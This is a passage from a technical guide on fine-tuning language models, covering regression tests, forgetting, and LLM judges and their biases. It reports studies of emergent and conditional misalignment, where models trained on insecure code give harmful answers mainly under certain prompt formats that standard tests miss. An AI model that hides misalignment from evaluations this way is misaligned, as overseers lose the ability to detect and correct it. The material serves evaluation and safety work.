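Part of Ministral's shift may be lost ability, since a model that knows less gives more false answers. The two newest models barely changed on average, but this doesn't show that they are immune. Gemma-4-31B still shifted by 0.425 in deception. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture, the adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers.

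Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody has yet compared them directly.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for SFT and RL. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the RL models' scores on six general tests barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell.

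They found that the further a model moved from the base model on the new task's prompts, measured as KL(*p*_base ‖ *p*_tuned), the more it forgot. A curve based on this number alone explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-recognition problem and 71% in the language models.

RL changes the model less than SFT does because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If RL rewards A and B equally, it moves the model towards 75% A and 25% B, which keeps their ratio. SFT on a teacher who always writes B moves the model towards 100% B. At those limits both models are always right, but the KL divergence from the base model, averaged over the tuned model's answers, is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 for RL and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for SFT.

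RL seems to cause less forgetting because it trains on on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout training, preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in models of up to 8 billion parameters, on tests that included refusals. SFT on answers sampled once from the initial model still caused forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially.

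The strongest reply is that SFT was badly tuned. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two sets of SFT settings. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, about one question in a test of 97, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most, SFT with other settings matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting.

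Poor settings probably don't explain everything, since Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from many runs. Joshi and colleagues also found that self-distillation, an on-policy method whose teacher is a copy of the model that has seen the example answer, worked across a wider range of settings than SFT. But it could also cause severe forgetting with the wrong settings.

RL can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models lost the ability to solve some of their own training problems while learning others. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an exception to the KL rule, in which the RL model moved further in KL than the SFT model but kept more of its old abilities. For the shop, trying a gentler SFT run first is cheaper than switching to RL.

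### Which countermeasures work?

Lower learning rates and shorter training also reduce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5% of it in GPT-4o by cutting the learning rate, while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the training task. In five of seven affected runs on open models, they could stop training before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of the new skill. They counted a saved model as safe if it did not differ statistically significantly from a control trained on secure code, so small effects could remain.

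Adding good data helps reduce misalignment, but it can also hide it. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they told a model trained on only 20% insecure code to format its answers like code, the rate was 22.3%. Further training on 10,000 good conversations didn't fully remove this hidden misalignment.

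Replay counters forgetting by mixing old data into the new. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. SFT on new data alone eventually drives the old behaviour's share to zero, but if a share λ of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps exactly that share. Real models don't follow this result as exactly, but replay did raise final programming scores for all three models in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*.

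There is weaker evidence that explicitly limiting drift from the original model reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which limits this drift, from RL and in most cases saw about the same balance of learning and forgetting. Their result is weak evidence about SFT, which lacks the on-policy data that protects RL against forgetting.

### What should a regression test contain?

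A judge that compares two replies to a customer will never see how the model handles a dangerous request. The shop needs a separate regression test, a fixed set of prompts that it runs on the model before and after every round of training. It should include:

- harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar, to catch both weaker refusals and needless new ones
- general tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning
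- open questions unrelated to the shop, scored separately for harm and for coherence
- the same questions inside the shop's own prompt and reply format, where hidden misalignment is most likely to show

The harm score should cover several behaviours. Domingues and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code and found that they scored zero on the eight original misalignment questions, but their answers had become more discriminatory.

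A test that finds no harmful answers also needs a large enough sample. If none of *n* independent answers is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred harmless answers therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.5% takes about 600.

Apparent losses need checking too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 3-point drop in common-sense scores that appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models but came from the way the test elicited answers. If a score falls, the shop should read some of the answers before concluding that training caused the drop.

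Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the adapter with the largest gain on the new task among those whose average score elsewhere falls by less than a set limit. The shop should set a separate limit for refusals, because in an average over nine categories, like the one Joshi and colleagues use, a 45-point drop in refusals would lower the average by only 5 points.

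## How is an LLM judge built into a fine-tuning pipeline?

A regression test checks whether fine-tuning has damaged the model, but the shop also needs to know whether the tuned model writes better replies than the base model. The shop can use an LLM judge to compare the replies, but it first has to decide what to show the judge, what to ask it and how to turn its verdicts into a result.

### Why not count matching words?

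Older automatic measures compare a response with a reference that a person wrote. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. One simple version of ROUGE is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

Suppose the staff wrote "We will refund the mug within five days." The reply "We will not refund the mug within five days" contains all eight of those words and scores 16/17, or 0.94. "Your money should arrive by Friday" contains none of them and scores 0, although it is the better reply.

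A judge can recognize that two differently worded replies mean the same thing, but it has biases. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as judges of summaries. For all but one, the less a model-written summary overlapped with a human-written one, the more the judge preferred the model's. A small judge might therefore give the shop's tuned model lower scores because its replies resemble the staff's.

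### What to ask the judge

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two replies or declares a tie. This suits the shop's question well, but the winning reply may still be bad.

The judge can also give each reply a score, say from 1 to 10. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models. Ten adapters need ten scores per message, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 verdicts. However, nobody has defined what an 8 means. Dettmers and colleagues suspected that this vagueness caused the wide margins of error in their scores and recommended pairwise comparisons instead.

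Scores also tend to bunch together. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good responses to 29 questions, 50 times each. The two responses' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the same judges usually picked a clear winner when they compared the responses directly. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise verdicts can exaggerate tiny differences. The scores may instead have been too coarse to capture real differences, and the experiment had no human labels to show which explanation is right.

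The judge needs a reference answer to check facts. If the shop gives it the correct refund from the order system, the judge only has to compare two amounts rather than work out the policy.

A rubric breaks quality into separate items. For summaries, Donati, Savino and Torroni (2025) proposed coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance and ordering, each with detailed criteria. Good rubrics also describe what the scores mean. The Stratosphere project, which develops the network security program Slips, has a judge rate how well an analysis of a security incident uses the evidence. In its *LLM-as-Judge Rubric for Slips IDS Risk Evaluation*, an analysis that cites no specific data gets 1 to 3 points, and one that covers all the significant evidence in precise detail gets 10. A program adds these points to those from five other items. Relying on a total would be risky for the shop, because a warm,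 clear reply with the wrong refund could still score high. The shop should check the refund amount separately, as pass or fail.

### The judge prompt and its answer

A pairwise prompt for the shop could have these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide which of two replies to a customer is better |
| Criteria | Follows the policy, answers the whole question, is polite, is no longer than necessary |
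| Facts | The returns policy and the details of the order |
| Material | The customer's message, then the replies, labelled A and B |
| Output | One sentence of reasoning, then a verdict in JSON: "A", "B" or "tie" |

JSON is a standard text format, so a program can reliably read a verdict written in it. If the program instead searched the judge's answer for the letter A, it would also match the first word of "A kinder reply would have apologized."

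The judge should write its reasoning before its verdict, because an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Dettmers and colleagues instead prompted their judge to give the scores first and the explanation afterwards. The order matters less for newer models that reason before they answer.

The program then checks that the verdict is one of the three allowed values and looks up which model wrote reply A. The judge should never see the models' names. If the verdict is unreadable, the program can ask the judge again, and after repeated failures it should record the verdict as missing. But an empty or broken reply from the tuned model counts as a loss, because dropping such cases would make the model look better than it is.

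### Order, ties and repeated runs

Judges often favour a reply because of its position, and telling them not to doesn't reliably help. In the QLoRA study, Dettmers and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ignore the order of the replies but still found a strong order effect. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes an experiment in which a prompt meant to remove bias made the judge overcorrect, choosing option A only 26.6% of the time.

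It is safer to ask twice and swap the replies:

| Verdict when the tuned reply is A | Verdict when it is B | Result for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Win |
| B | A | Loss |
| A | A | Tie |
| B | B | Tie |

If either run gives a tie, the shop can count the pair as a tie. It can also halve the number of judge calls by asking once per pair and choosing the order of the two answers at random. Position bias then cancels out on average, but it still adds noise.

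Verdicts also vary between identical runs. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Yagubyan found that a temperature of zero made verdicts more consistent, but not perfectly so, because small rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change an answer.

At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of the runs on each question gave a different verdict from the majority. On a typical question the figure was 4% to 6%, but on one it was 56%. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so verdicts should be steadier when the difference is clearer. The order of the responses also changed at random between runs, so some of the disagreement may be due to position bias rather than chance.

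On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. That many runs may be worthwhile when a single verdict matters, as when a judge labels a preference pair for training. For estimating a win rate, it is better to judge more messages than to repeat runs on the same ones. Suppose the judge picks the tuned model in 90% of runs on half the messages and in 10% of runs on the other half. With 600 runs, judging 600 messages once each gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, while judging 200 messages three times each gives 3.1.

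Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict doesn't remove a consistent bias or the effect of the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan switched to a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. The shop should therefore choose its prompt before it sees any results.

### From verdicts to win rates and ratings

The usual formula for the win rate counts a tie as half a win:

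win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / comparisons

If the tuned model wins 150 of 300 comparisons, loses 90 and ties 60, its win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win, or 62.5% if ties are left out. A report should state which rule it uses.

For more than two models, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected score of the first is

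*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

In the Elo system, a model rated 1,100 should beat one rated 1,000 about 64% of the time. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the expected score, here 0.64 for the stronger model. With *K* = 32, the stronger model gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses.

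Elo was designed for players whose strength changes, so recent games count more than old ones. A finished language model doesn't change, but its rating still depends on the order in which the program processes the verdicts. *Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo for language models. One remedy is to shuffle the verdicts many times and average the ratings. Another is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one strength per language model from all the verdicts at once, so their order doesn't matter. DPO also uses Bradley–Terry, but with one reward per response.

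Neither method corrects for the judge's biases, so if the judge favours long replies, models that write them will get higher ratings. A win rate is enough when there are only two models to compare, the base model and the tuned one.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval, the benchmark in the SimPO comparison, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. For each of 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. This measure is easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal responses from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

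Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of the same length. It uses logistic regression to predict the judge's preference on an instruction *x*:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*) + ψγₓ)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, extra words make little difference beyond a certain point. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard for the baseline.

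After fitting the formula, the program sets Δ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. If θ and the last term are zero, φ is 1, and a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.76), or 68%. Without the length term, it is 50%.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was asked for concise or detailed responses. The model ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous responses, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

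The length correction can also be abused. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, so it makes sense to report the ordinary win rate too.

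The shop can't estimate γₓ well from a single pair of models. AlpacaEval uses more than a hundred. The shop could instead fit just θ and φ, which works if the difference in length varies between messages. If the tuned model's replies are always about 50 words longer, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Sometimes the longer reply is also better because it answers a question the shorter one missed.

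### Guanaco, an early complete case

The Guanaco chatbots from the QLoRA study were among the first to go through this whole process. Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on 9,209 examples from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, who also ranked the replies. The training was ordinary SFT on the top-ranked replies, with rank-64 QLoRA adapters on every layer. Training the largest model took 24 hours on one GPU.

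GPT-4 gave Guanaco's and ChatGPT's responses to 80 prompts scores out of ten. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco model got 99.3% of ChatGPT's total score, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. It got 96.7% when ChatGPT's response came first and 101.9% when its own did, so the chatbot whose response came first scored higher both times.

GPT-4 and crowd workers also compared the models in pairs. The table shows some of the Elo ratings.

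| Model | Rating from people | Rating from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 |

People ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight models, and GPT-4 ranked it last. On individual comparisons, GPT-4's agreement with the human majority vote was 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. People didn't agree well with each other either, with a kappa of 0.42.

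GPT-4 also rated its own outputs much higher than people did. The human ratings imply that it beats Guanaco 65B 71% of the time, while GPT-4's ratings imply 87%. Dettmers and colleagues saw this as a possible bias towards its own outputs, but part of the gap could arise without such a bias because noisy human verdicts push ratings closer together.

The 99.3% figure suggested that Guanaco was closer to ChatGPT than the measure could establish, because a model that loses every comparison by 8 points to 9 still gets 89% of its rival's score. The 13-billion-parameter Guanaco got 90.4% of ChatGPT's score in 2023, but on AlpacaEval in March 2024 its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 3.0%, compared with 19.3% for a later version of ChatGPT's model. The choice of prompts also affected the result. On 953 prompts from OASST1's validation data, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly above Guanaco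 65B.

The study also included an ordinary exam, MMLU, which ranked the models very differently. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on FLAN v2, a collection of academic tasks, scored 63.9% on MMLU, but the judge gave it only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score. Guanaco scored 62.2% on MMLU, slightly below the untuned model's 63.4%. Training had made Guanaco a much better chatbot but no better at exam questions, and both measures were needed to show this.

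### A small model for security alerts

Stratosphere wanted a model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, and explain alerts from Slips, which detects attacks on computer networks. In Stratosphere's *Summarization Fine-Tuning*, four models summarized each of 532 incidents, and a judge scored the summaries. Stratosphere used the best-scoring summary of each incident as the SFT example, but dropped incidents whose best summary scored below 4 out of 10 or was too short or too long. It set aside a tenth of the remaining incidents for testing. It then trained a LoRA adapter for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the base model's weights stored in 4 bits, for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

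In the test, the judge gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, ranked the summaries of five models at once. Stratosphere shuffled their labels for every incident. Stratosphere's *Summarization Fine-Tuned Model* (2026) gives the results for 47 incidents:

| Model | Average score out of 10 | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.89 | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.87 | 29.8% |
| Tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.70 | 19.1% |
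| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.57 | 8.5% |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.36 | 0% |

The tuned model's gain over the untuned model is large. The evidence that it beats a model twice its size is weak, because it ranked first in only nine incidents to the larger model's four, and their average scores are almost equal. Shuffling the answers prevents a fixed position advantage, but with 47 incidents and five positions, each model appeared in the first position only about nine times, so some imbalance could remain.

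A more serious problem is that gpt-oss-120b had also chosen the training examples. The fine-tuned model may have learned to write better summaries, or just summaries that this judge scores highly. Stratosphere noticed that the judge rewarded completeness and penalized concise summaries that might be more useful to an analyst. No people rated the summaries. The test also covered only incidents that at least one of the original four models had handled acceptably, because Stratosphere filtered the data before splitting it.

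Stratosphere's *Risk Fine-Tuned Model* (2026) shows how missing cases can inflate a model's win rate. A second adapter, which explains the causes and risks of incidents, came first in 25 of 67 cases (37.3%), close to GPT-4o's 40.3%. But the breakdown by incident type covers only 52 cases and includes all 25 wins, so an overall rate calculated from it would be 48%.

In June, Stratosphere tested one adapter for all three tasks, and its *Unified Fine-Tuned Model* (2026) lists the results next to older figures for the other models. The shares of first places on the risk task add up to only 86.6%, although every incident should have a winner. The new model therefore can't have been in the same contest as the others, and its place in the table is weak evidence of how it compares with them.

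### DPO for financial questions

Pavlyshenko and Bulka (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization Using Synthetic Data*, adapted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to finance using LoRA and QLoRA at rank 64. They used a dataset of 177,000 examples covering six tasks and held out 5% for testing. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score across the six tasks rose only from 4.13 to 4.20, and the question-answering score fell from 4.77 to 4.67.

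They then made 33,000 preference pairs for question answering. The chosen response in each pair was the dataset's original answer, and the rejected one was a version GPT-4o had rewritten to leave out important information, add irrelevant material or change the tone. After DPO, the score rose to 4.89.

That is 0.22 points above the SFT model but only 0.12 above the original, which was already close to the maximum score. Pavlyshenko and Bulka give no margin of error or human ratings. They report the DPO model's score on only one of the six tasks, so the model may have got worse on the others. The small gains from SFT could also be due to the learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is very low for an adapter.

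Pairs like these teach a model to avoid artificial faults, and the judge may simply be good at detecting the same faults. Checking whether the answers contain the right figures would be more informative. For tasks with fixed labels, such as sorting texts by topic, a program could measure accuracy without a judge.

### Keeping the final test separate

Choosing the highest-scoring of many models tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose the shop trains 20 adapters that are all exactly as good as the base model and tests each against it on 100 messages. Each win rate has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, even though its true win rate is 50%.

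The shop splits the data into three parts before training. It trains on the largest part and uses the second, the development set, as often as it likes to compare learning rates, checkpoints and judge prompts. It uses the third, the final test set, only once, to evaluate the chosen adapter. All messages from one customer should go into the same part, because otherwise a test message could be a follow-up to a conversation the model trained on.

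Slips lacks this separation. Stratosphere's *Fine-Tuning Evaluation Methodology* includes a step that uses results on the held-out incidents to suggest changes to the data and training settings, which turns the test set into a development set. Stratosphere's *Unified Fine-Tuning* describes three versions of the combined model. Stratosphere compared their win rates and kept the second. It also made a new random split to train this model but tested it on the old test incidents, so some of those incidents may have been in the training data.

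The final test should also use a new judge. A judge that has labelled preference pairs, filtered examples or helped to choose the adapter has already pushed the model toward replies that it scores highly, and testing on new messages doesn't remove that influence. The shop could use one company's model as the judge during development and an unrelated model from another company for the final test. Staff should label a sample of the same comparisons without knowing which model wrote which reply.

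Before the final run, the shop should write down the judge's exact version, the prompt, the temperature and the rule for ties. If the result is disappointing and the shop goes back to training, the test messages become part of the development set. The shop can then build a new test set from messages that arrive later.

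## How reliable are LLM judges?

LLM judges became popular because Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other, as recounted in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) puts the agreement at over 80% on general chat tasks. How good that figure is depends on how often two raters would agree by chance.

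### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the shop's staff and a judge both compare the tuned model's replies with the base model's on 100 messages, and neither declares a tie.

| | Judge prefers tuned | Judge prefers base |
|---|---|---|
| Staff prefer tuned | 65 | 5 |
| Staff prefer base | 15 | 15 |

They agree on 80 messages. But the staff chose the tuned model 70% of the time and the judge chose it 80% of the time. If the judge's choices had nothing to do with the staff's, they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of messages. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 38% the judge gets right:

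κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the staff and the judge had both chosen each model half the time, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa is not very informative when almost every item has the same label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checking whether descriptions were faithful agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses. Its kappa was still 0 because it passed every response, which made chance agreement 102 out of 105 as well. The judge missed all three unfaithful descriptions, but three cases are too few to show how well it detects them.

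Kappa also shows that matching human raters can be an easy standard to meet. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares its best judges with human raters on two datasets. On PandaLM, which contains pairs of answers to general instructions, the best judge's kappa was 0.75 and the human raters' was 0.92. On graded answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62 and the human raters only 0.56. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore groups items by how much the human raters agree and compares the judge with people within each group.

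### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April, and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items where one answer is objectively correct, many of them in maths and programming. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The table shows six of the judges.

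| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On MT-Bench, agreement was about 85%, but kappa was only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, but chance can explain only part of it. Their agreement figure excludes comparisons that people had called ties, whereas kappa apparently includes them. If the three verdicts (a win for either answer, or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement on the same items would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement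 of only about 65%.

An independent test in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) supports this reading. It ran five of the same models on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted ties. With a plain prompt, the models agreed with people 58% to 66% of the time, probably because they named a winner in many comparisons where people saw none. A reported agreement rate therefore means little without the rule for counting ties.

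JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly than MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Small differences in kappa still shouldn't decide the choice of judge. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a lower kappa, so agreement and kappa may not have been calculated from the same items there either.

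Norman and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the same judges might do better in normal use. Newer models have done well on tasks with definite answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers to knowledge questions, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether two database entries described the same thing. Its kappa with the annotators' consensus was 0.87, compared with 0.90 between the two annotators. The shop can expect similar reliability when a judge compares a refund amount with the correct one, but less when it decides which of two polite replies is kinder.

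### Position bias

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased. Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times and measured consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992, but when they showed it every MT-Bench pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency and favoured one position about 63% of the time.

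A judge can have almost no overall preference for either position and still depend heavily on the order. MiniMax M2.7 was only 2 percentage points away from an even split between first and second replies, yet 18.1% of its verdicts changed when the replies swapped places. Its preferences for the first reply in some pairs and the second in others must have nearly cancelled out. Some of the changes were random, since about 6% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict even without a swap. Yang and colleagues found that a similar share of this model's verdicts, 14.7%, changed after a swap on LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer has attractive but superficial features.

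The order in which a judge sees the answers usually matters more on hard items. Across 17 judges, swapping the order changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, where GPT-4o-mini reached 38%. The strongest judges were the exception. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed 3.8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench.

### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

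Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reached a different conclusion with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared, then had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better, which left 291 pairs. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the change:

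share flipped = verdicts that went from right to wrong / verdicts that were right before

The share was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23% for DeepSeek-R1, 31% for o4-mini and 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was highest, at 74%, for Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging.

The two studies measured different things. A correlation across natural answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of the answers' other differences. If longer answers in a benchmark tend to be slightly worse, a judge that favors length can show zero correlation. If they tend to be better, even an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation. Rewriting the answers changes their length while keeping their ranking the same, so it tests more directly whether length can affect the judge's verdicts.

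The five judges Soumik tested were also in Norman and colleagues' study, so Soumik's results show how much the method matters. Soumik used 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a padded version that was nearly three times as long on average but contained no new facts. The last column gives the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

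| Judge | Correlation with length, natural answers | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Three of the five judges clearly favoured padding. With only 50 pairs, the small negative figures for the other two could be due to chance. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges preferred it at least 88% of the time.

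JudgeBiasBench probably overstates bias in strong judges, because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. Across all 12 kinds of bias it covers, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a clear bias, with 1,087 correct verdicts becoming wrong and only 118 wrong ones becoming correct. All the judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

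The shop can check its judge for length bias without rewriting any replies. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. If the shop's judge agrees with the staff on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, it favours long replies.

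Formatting may now be a bigger problem than length. Soumik showed the judges answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. The preference for Markdown, measured in the same way as the preference for padding, was between +0.40 and +0.76 for every judge except GPT-4o, at +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If SFT on the staff's letters teaches the shop's model to write plain prose, such a judge could prefer the base model's replies because they use bullet points. Removing the formatting from both replies before judging avoids this.

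Changes in spacing may matter too, but the evidence is limited. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to texts and concluded that these changes caused more errors in four judges than paraphrasing did, but they used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark. On student essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of exact copies, compared with 35% to 52.5% of the reformatted versions, so most of the errors can't come from the formatting.

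### What happens when the judge changes?

Newer or larger judges aren't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and the best result from any judge in the study.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
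|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3 | 67.8 | GLM-5.1, 90.0 |
| PandaLM | 77.9 | 76.9 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5 | 68.8 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2 |
| Technical questions | 59.5 | 53.0 | GLM-5.1, 68.0 |

The only statistically reliable gains between one model and the next one up came from moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 points. But stronger judges were less biased. Adding fixed, harmless padding changed about 13% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, compared with 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

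A win rate can therefore change because the judge changed, even if the replies are the same. If the shop's provider retires the judge mid-project, the shop should rescore the old adapters with the new judge before comparing them with new ones.

Using several votes instead of one helps little, because the votes aren't independent. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same Qwen3 judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation between its errors was at least 0.94, and five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers.

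### Which remedies work?

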